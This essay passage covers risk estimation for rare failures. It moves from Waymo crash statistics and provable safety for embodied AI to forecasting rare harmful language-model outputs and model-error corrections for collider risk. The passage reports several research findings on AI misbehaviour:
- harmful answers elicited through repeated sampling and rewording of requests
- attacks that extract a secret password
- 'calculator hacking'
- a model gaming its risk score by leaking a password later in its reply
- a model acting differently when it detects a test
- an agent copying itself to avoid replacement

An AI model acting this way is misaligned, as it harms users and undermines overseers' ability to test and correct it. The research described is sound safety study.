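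They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended simulations, pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They also noted that the human benchmark changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

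### Waymo's record

Ten years later, one company has driven almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs taxis without drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas:

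| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, that makes about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the total is about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. These totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

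American rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, but many human drivers never call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because busy city centres are more dangerous than suburbs.

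Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same basic method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles. The paper comes from Waymo's own research programme, but other researchers can download the crash list and repeat the calculations. Insurance claims provide a separate check. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the taxis led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did, and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars.

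Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, where the figures were 88 and 169, perhaps because even a carefully driven car cannot easily avoid being hit from behind.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo could have a lower crash rate than the average and still a higher one than a sober, attentive driver. Some of the taxis are also empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. That cannot explain much of the gap, since airbags inflate with or without passengers, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

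Waymo has still driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had caused no deaths over that distance, it would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires to show that it was no worse. Waymo acknowledges this and includes deaths only in its broader categories. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

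The low rate of serious injuries is a good reason to expect a low rate of deaths, because both depend on speed and impact. It is a weaker reason if self-driving cars sometimes kill people in ways that human drivers rarely do. The mileage provides almost no evidence about even rarer events, such as an attacker taking control of many cars at once.

### Proving a limit before release

A developer would like to know about rare failures before putting thousands of cars on the road. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for embodied AI, or AI that controls a physical machine such as a car, a drone or a surgical robot. The proposed standard, "provable probabilistic safety", in effect adds a demand for proof to probable safety, so the developer would have to prove that the machine's failure rate is below a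 stated limit.

They start from scenarios. One scenario might be a cyclist swerving around a parked van in the rain. Let *P* be the distribution of scenarios, which gives the probability of meeting each one, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the machine fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it does not. The residual risk is the average of *f* over the distribution, and it must be below a threshold θ:

E_P[f(x)] < θ

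Suppose 99.9% of a car's trips are ordinary and it crashes on one in 10 million of them. The other 0.1% involve black ice, and it crashes on one in 10,000 of those. The residual risk is then about one in 5 million per trip, and half of it comes from the trips with black ice.

Developers already estimate such averages by running many virtual trips in simulators and counting the crashes. But simulators model the car and the world imperfectly, so the real crash rate may be higher than the simulated one.

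At the other extreme, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a machine is safe in every possible scenario, so that *f*(*x*) is always 0. This works for simple systems, but for a car in a city, the calculation becomes impossibly long, or the mathematicians must make assumptions so cautious that they classify many safe situations as dangerous. He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has proved free of crashes.

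Their proposal lies between the two. The developer proves complete safety for whatever set of scenarios it can, and uses simulation for the rest. For those remaining scenarios, it adds up four quantities and shows that the total is below θ:

- the failure rate in simulation
- the largest plausible error from running a limited number of simulations
- the largest plausible error from differences between the simulated car and the real one
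- the largest plausible error from differences between the simulated world and the real one

Suppose θ is 10 failures per million trips and the simulated rate is 2. If the three errors are at most 1, 2 and 3 per million, the total is at most 8, which is below θ, so the car passes. More computing time can reduce the sampling error almost to nothing, but it does not reduce the other two. If the developer can only say that the simulated world may be off by 20 per million, the car fails however many trips the developer simulates. He and colleagues treat measuring these gaps as an unsolved research problem, so their paper is a plan for future work and does not prove anything about existing cars.

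The cited thresholds are one failure in a billion flight-hours for aircraft, one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population" for self-driving cars. The units are too different to compare directly. The threshold for cars comes from a survey in which half the respondents found that level of risk acceptable, so it reflects public opinion rather than an engineering finding.

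Simulating ordinary trips is also wasteful, because almost nothing happens on them. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a 2026 method for concentrating on the dangerous ones. DNV's researchers first train a simple statistical model to predict where failures are likely. They then test those situations far more often than they would occur in practice, and weight the results to correct for this. If a certain kind of sudden braking happens on one trip in 10,000 but makes up half of the tests, each result from it is multiplied by 1/5,000 before averaging.

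The method gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling for a simulated cruise-control system and a simulated drone. DNV stresses that these limits hold only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are right.

### How a good record can mislead

All of these methods depend on knowing the distribution of scenarios. In the black-ice example, suppose the developer took its weather data from a mild region, and in the new city 1% of trips involve ice instead of 0.1%. With the same software, the car's crash rate rises from 1 in 5 million trips to about 1 in 900,000. A real driving record has the same weakness, since Waymo's miles in Phoenix are poor evidence about Minneapolis in January. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

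He and his colleagues deal with part of this by separating conditions that do not react to the car, such as the weather, from those that do. They would assume the worst reasonably possible behaviour from people who might deliberately confuse the car, because that behaviour has no stable frequency to measure.

A record also loses value when the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Strictly, this means every update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. That is too harsh if the update changes one small function, but nobody has a reliable way to decide how much of the old record should carry over. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software versions, because separate figures would be less precise. Before each release, it judges whether the new version is safe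 enough using its own tests and a safety case, rather than offering the pooled record as proof.

The most serious problem is that the cars run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same situation, while human drivers make different mistakes at different times. In Phoenix in December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, though nobody was hurt. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars incorrectly predicted where it would go.

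A faulty update could do this on a much larger scale, as one did in the American telephone network. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers had installed new software in AT&T's long-distance switches a few weeks earlier, and it contained a hidden fault. When one switch restarted, its messages caused others to restart, and the trouble spread through the network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the target allowed in 180 years.

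For this kind of failure, the number of trials is the number of updates, not the number of miles driven. The rule of three requires independent trials, and ten thousand cars that receive the same update on the same night count as one trial. After 50 updates without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster is 3/50, or 6% per update, however many millions of miles the cars have driven.

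Suppose a fleet has 200 ordinary injury crashes a year, and a 1 in 100 chance each year of an update that causes 2,000 more before the company can withdraw it. This risk adds only 20 crashes a year on average, which looks minor beside 200. There is about a 90% chance that a ten-year record will include no such update.

### Why the criterion suits cars better than reactors

Even so, probable safety works better for ordinary crashes than for most of the dangers people want to apply it to, because injury crashes are frequent enough to count. Suppose a new software version drives 30 million miles before the next one replaces it. At the rates in Waymo's table, human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo about 20, so the company could compare even a single version with human drivers. If the version caused no serious injury, the rule of three would put its rate of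 serious injuries below 0.1 per million miles, half the human rate. Software updates are therefore a manageable problem when testing for injuries, but not when testing for deaths.

Each crash also does limited harm. A bad one may kill several people, but it does not make a region uninhabitable, and the company can keep learning from its mistakes. Insurers can price losses that are frequent, limited and mostly independent, and if a company underestimates its crash rate, the claims will soon show it. Reactor operators had no comparable feedback on the chance of a meltdown.

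Self-driving cars can also be compared with a familiar alternative, human drivers, who already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Keeping self-driving cars off the road therefore carries risk too. This fits Kaplan and Garrick's point that people accept a risk only by comparison with other options. A regulator can tell that a crash rate of 0.67 is lower than one of 3.77 without knowing the rate to within 20%.

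These advantages do not extend to failures across a whole fleet, which are rare, large and strongly correlated. An insurer that covers every car in a fleet cannot count on the cars that don't crash to offset those that do if they all fail on the same day. Companies can reduce the danger by releasing each update to a few cars first. But crash statistics cannot measure the danger that remains, so a regulator should ask about updates and remote attacks separately.

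### Certifying other AI systems

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose extending statistical limits to AI used for purposes other than driving. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to control risk but do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Their proposal separates deciding what is acceptable from measuring the risk. A public authority would first set a maximum probability of failure and define the range of inputs to which it applies. A testing program would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without access to its internal workings.

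Levy and Perl's test takes an input, such as a camera image, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these numbers and uses the curve to estimate how often the system would give a wrong answer. A second program repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. Levy and Perl also apply the method to an automatic braking system.

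The fitted curve is a weak point because it has the fewest data where the rarest failures lie. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the numbers do not always follow a bell curve, for example when language models are given sentences with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks. A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the one alteration in a million that works.

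Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, since flight controls must meet the one-in-a-billion limit and regulators certify the software. But regulators do not measure that software's failure rate. According to the industry's software standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, there is no numerical limit on errors because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. The standard instead specifies how to write and check the programs. Aviation is a good precedent for setting a numerical target for a whole aircraft, but not for certifying software by a statistical test.

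## Language models: estimating how often a rare harmful answer occurs

People send language models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), far more than any developer can test. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 query in 10 million. A developer who tries 10,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one, but a billion queries from the public would produce about 100. If none of the developer's 10,000 queries gets a seriously harmful answer, the rule of three only supports an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate, which would allow 300,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

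Trying each query once also misses failures, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but reached 64% after repeated tries, so a test with one answer per request would not show the difference between the two models.

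### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them researchers at Anthropic, use near misses to predict failures that have not appeared in testing. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a single answer will show the harmful behaviour. Two queries that have produced only refusals may have very different values of *p*, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million.

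They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the most dangerous queries, Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

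ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same amount. In this invented example, the number of zeros halves each time:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
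| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The developer in this example would probably see no harmful answers in 1,000 tests, but could predict that at least one of the next 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer 10% of the time.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen level of danger and the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

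To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

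Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean forecasting for a deployment a million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect longer forecasts to work, but checking one would require measuring an enormous number of queries.

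### Estimating the probability directly

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studied a simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The researchers fed random text to tiny language models with one to four layers to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

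One method was importance sampling, which tests the inputs most likely to produce the token more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for this, as DNV did with rare driving failures. The other, activation extrapolation, works without finding any input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before it chose a token. They split each record into two parts, which they assumed varied independently. They could then pair the first part of any record with the second part of any other, which turned 65,000 records into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token.

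Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in activation extrapolation because the inputs that cause some failures may be too hard to find. Their example is a hash function, a program that scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. It is easy to estimate the chance that a random input produces a chosen string, even though finding such an input is infeasible. A model that misbehaves only when given a well-hidden cue might pose the same problem.

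Later work on the same test models makes the comparison less clear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

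Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For a 1 in a billion event, it might estimate nine steps of about 1 in 10 each and multiply the probabilities. Its estimates were less biased but varied more in accuracy from token to token. It often did best when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team would therefore have to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing a method.

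The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how the distribution of inputs changes through each layer of a network. With about the computing needed for 5,695 ordinary samples, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. But these were small, untrained networks with random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for networks of that kind. If it worked on trained models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data.

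Angell and colleagues have come closer to practical use by applying importance sampling to whole answers. They make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then collect answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

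### When the average loss says little

All of these methods estimate how often a harmful answer occurs, but the formula for risk also includes how much harm each answer does, which may vary enormously. Most sets of dangerous instructions lead to no harm, but one might help somebody carry out a major attack.

Losses are heavy-tailed if very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In a common model, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The number α is the tail exponent, and it determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare. The following figures hold for losses that follow this rule exactly:

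| Tail exponent α | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is | Share of total harm from the worst 1% of events | Extra data needed to halve the error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 66% | about 2,000 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | no finite average | no amount is enough |

With an exponent of 1.1, the average of a thousand observed losses will usually be well below the true average, because the sample probably lacks the huge losses that account for most of the true average. With an exponent of 1 or less, the observed average keeps growing as larger losses occur. Real losses have an upper limit, so a true average exists, but it depends heavily on events near that limit that nobody has observed.

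For this reason, Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers should study the tail instead of average performance. A model that passes 99.9% of tests may still be very dangerous, depending on what happens in the other 0.1%. AI has caused too few very large losses for anyone to estimate their tail exponent with confidence, so a good estimate of how often harmful answers occur does not yet give a good estimate of the expected harm.

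### Training a model to have a predictable tail

The straight line that Jones and colleagues use is also an assumption about a tail, here the tail of danger scores. The forecast will be too low if the scores of the worst queries rise faster than the line, or if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set missed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this problem with real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

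A better forecasting formula cannot fix this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a much larger set that stood in for deployment. They used the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error.

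This is dangerous because a model can also become easier to predict by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a query's risk score.

In the main language experiment, a small model had a secret password it was not supposed to reveal. Each test set contained 44 attempts to extract the password, and each deployment set contained 891. About 0.3% of the attempts were especially strong attacks, so a test set usually had none and a deployment set usually had at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model simply to lower its risk scores. Both kinds of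 training made leaks extremely unlikely.

In a second experiment, a software agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to do the task better reduced it just as much. Correcting the forecasts afterwards with a simple formula raised these reductions to factors of 52 and 26, respectively.

Earlier training attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts had ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. A model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, where the score did not count it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

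The largest models trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on the most capable models. It also needs many examples of the kinds of query the deployed model will receive.

### Users who search for failures

The rate of harmful answers per query depends on who is asking. Most users take whatever answer they get, but somebody who wants a harmful answer can reword a refused request or repeat it. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a program that sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

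Rewording a request can be even more effective at getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, not designed to defeat the safety training. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but its most successful rewording had a 28% chance.

Suppose a developer correctly estimates that ordinary users will get 100 harmful answers in a billion queries. Then somebody finds a wording that gets a harmful answer 28% of the time and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it once each. They get another 2,800 harmful answers, which raises the overall rate to 29 times the estimate. The rate rose even though the model didn't change, because the estimate covered only ordinary users.

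Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts when the first assumption fails. When they made forecasts from the mildest attempts to extract the password and checked them against the stronger ones, the squared error more than quadrupled. Training on the same mismatch largely corrected this, but it required examples of the stronger attacks.

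A developer facing attackers would do better to estimate how much effort a successful attack takes, in attempts or hours of skilled work. Combining this with an estimate of how many people will try gives the kind of calculation that Anterola and colleagues use for cybercrime. The calculation still cannot account for attack methods that nobody has found yet.

### When ordinary use changes

Even without attackers, people's use of a model changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic. In total they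 analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of content that OpenAI's older tests cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. On average, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same; its advantage was in the categories that changed most.

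The worst forecast predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs, including its tools. With a perfect copy of those conditions, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked over a few months were therefore a fairly small problem for these categories.

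This is encouraging, but the misbehaviour was fairly common. The researchers set their limit for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, or 30,000 cases in a billion queries. They also left out business customers and programmers who connect to the model directly, and those groups may use it differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as one part of a safety review that also includes targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

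### When the harm is not in a single answer

Most of these estimates are for a single answer, and Wu and Hilton's are for a single token. An AI agent may take thousands of actions on one task. If each action had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm, a task of 10,000 actions would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. But an agent's actions depend on one another, and harm may come from a combination of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that steps which look acceptable one at a time can add up to an unacceptable outcome, and that the company's existing tests had missed such failures.

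Answers to short questions may also be poor evidence of how an agent behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of asking a model whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced. The question states the facts and asks for a yes or no. A real agent might have to work out from a mass of emails and chat messages that it was about to be replaced, and it could respond in many more ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that how well such answers predict an agent's behaviour is still an open question.

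A developer could treat the whole task as one trial and estimate the chance that it ends badly. That would measure the right thing, but long tasks cost far more to run than short queries, so the developer could run fewer trials. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user's side. This would require multiplying the correction weights from every turn, which tends to make estimates less reliable as the conversation gets longer.

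### Why a forecast is still worth making

A developer who makes no forecast still has to decide whether to release the model, and will often rely on the absence of failures in testing. That is weaker evidence than a forecast from the same tests. If 1,000 queries produce no harmful answers, the developer cannot tell whether the riskiest query had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing one. Elicitation probabilities distinguish these cases and identify the queries that need attention first.

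Other people can also check a forecast. Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, so readers can see the 21-fold error and its likely cause. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is safe in every situation. He compares safety research to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about a drug more reliable and easier to challenge.

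A forecast can do harm if people trust it too much. The WildChat results show that forecasts can be too low for every model in a group, so comparing the models would not reveal the problem. A developer should say which users and queries the forecast covers, how far it extends beyond the test, and how large its past errors were. If those errors were often tenfold, a forecast just under the limit is not good enough.

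Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. If the highest ones start to rise, the developer may be able to act before the first harmful answer appears. Continued measurement would also reveal some changes in how people use the model, which tests before release cannot detect.

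## Safety bounds computed from a model, and the chance that the model is wrong

OpenAI's researchers could check their forecasts against real traffic after a model's release. Physicists who calculate the chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth can't check their estimates this way, so the estimates are only as reliable as the argument used to produce them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far a tiny calculated probability can be trusted when the argument behind it may contain a mistake.

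Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that". The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and his colleagues work through an example in which the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were:

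| | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from model error, the possibility that the theory or argument behind the calculation is wrong.

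Refining the calculation therefore barely helps. If the physicists improved their work until the calculated risk was one in a trillion, the total risk would fall only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a low overall estimate.

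The correction matters much less for common harms. Adding one in a million to a 10% risk changes nothing that anyone would notice.

### Choosing the last two numbers

Ord and colleagues suggest retraction rates as a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed. One statistical study estimated that if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Serious errors must be more common than retractions, because many never lead to one. However, a collider safety report gets far more attention than an ordinary medical paper.

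An assessor can also look inside the argument. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Each part has failed in well-known cases. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

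Long arguments give more opportunities for error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of its own kind. They noted that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

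The safety argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a separate argument for it.

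But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the strangelet argument, the estimated risk went down. The risk we assume if an argument fails should be the one a well-informed person would assign after learning of the failure, with all other evidence still in place. For a collider, that evidence includes the lack of any confirmed way for it to destroy a planet. A physicist might reasonably assign a risk far below 0.15%, though the reasons would need checking too.

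If someone puts the chance of a flaw between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk given a flaw between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw adds between one in a billion and one in 10,000 to their estimate of the total risk. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for estimating risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough numbers because risk managers often have only contested expert judgements, and because doing nothing is also a choice.

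Uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. They also address the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel.

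The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The main safety analysis of black holes at the LHC gives three arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. And any black hole that could still consume the Earth within the Earth's natural lifetime would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. As with reactor pumps, a shared cause of failure would invalidate this calculation. Here, that cause might be a mistaken theory or a shared wish to see the machine run.

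### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some AI researchers want developers to prove limits on risk in a similar way, by calculating them from an explicit model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures and a model might behave differently when it detects a test. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, before engineers had a good theory of structures, collapsed within ten years. The rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

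A guaranteed safe system, on their definition, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not

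One of their examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for laboratories to make. The world model describes how molecules cause disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier approves a sequence only if the risk is below a cautious limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the sequence. The proposal for provable probabilistic safety in cars has much the same structure, with a driving simulator as its world model.

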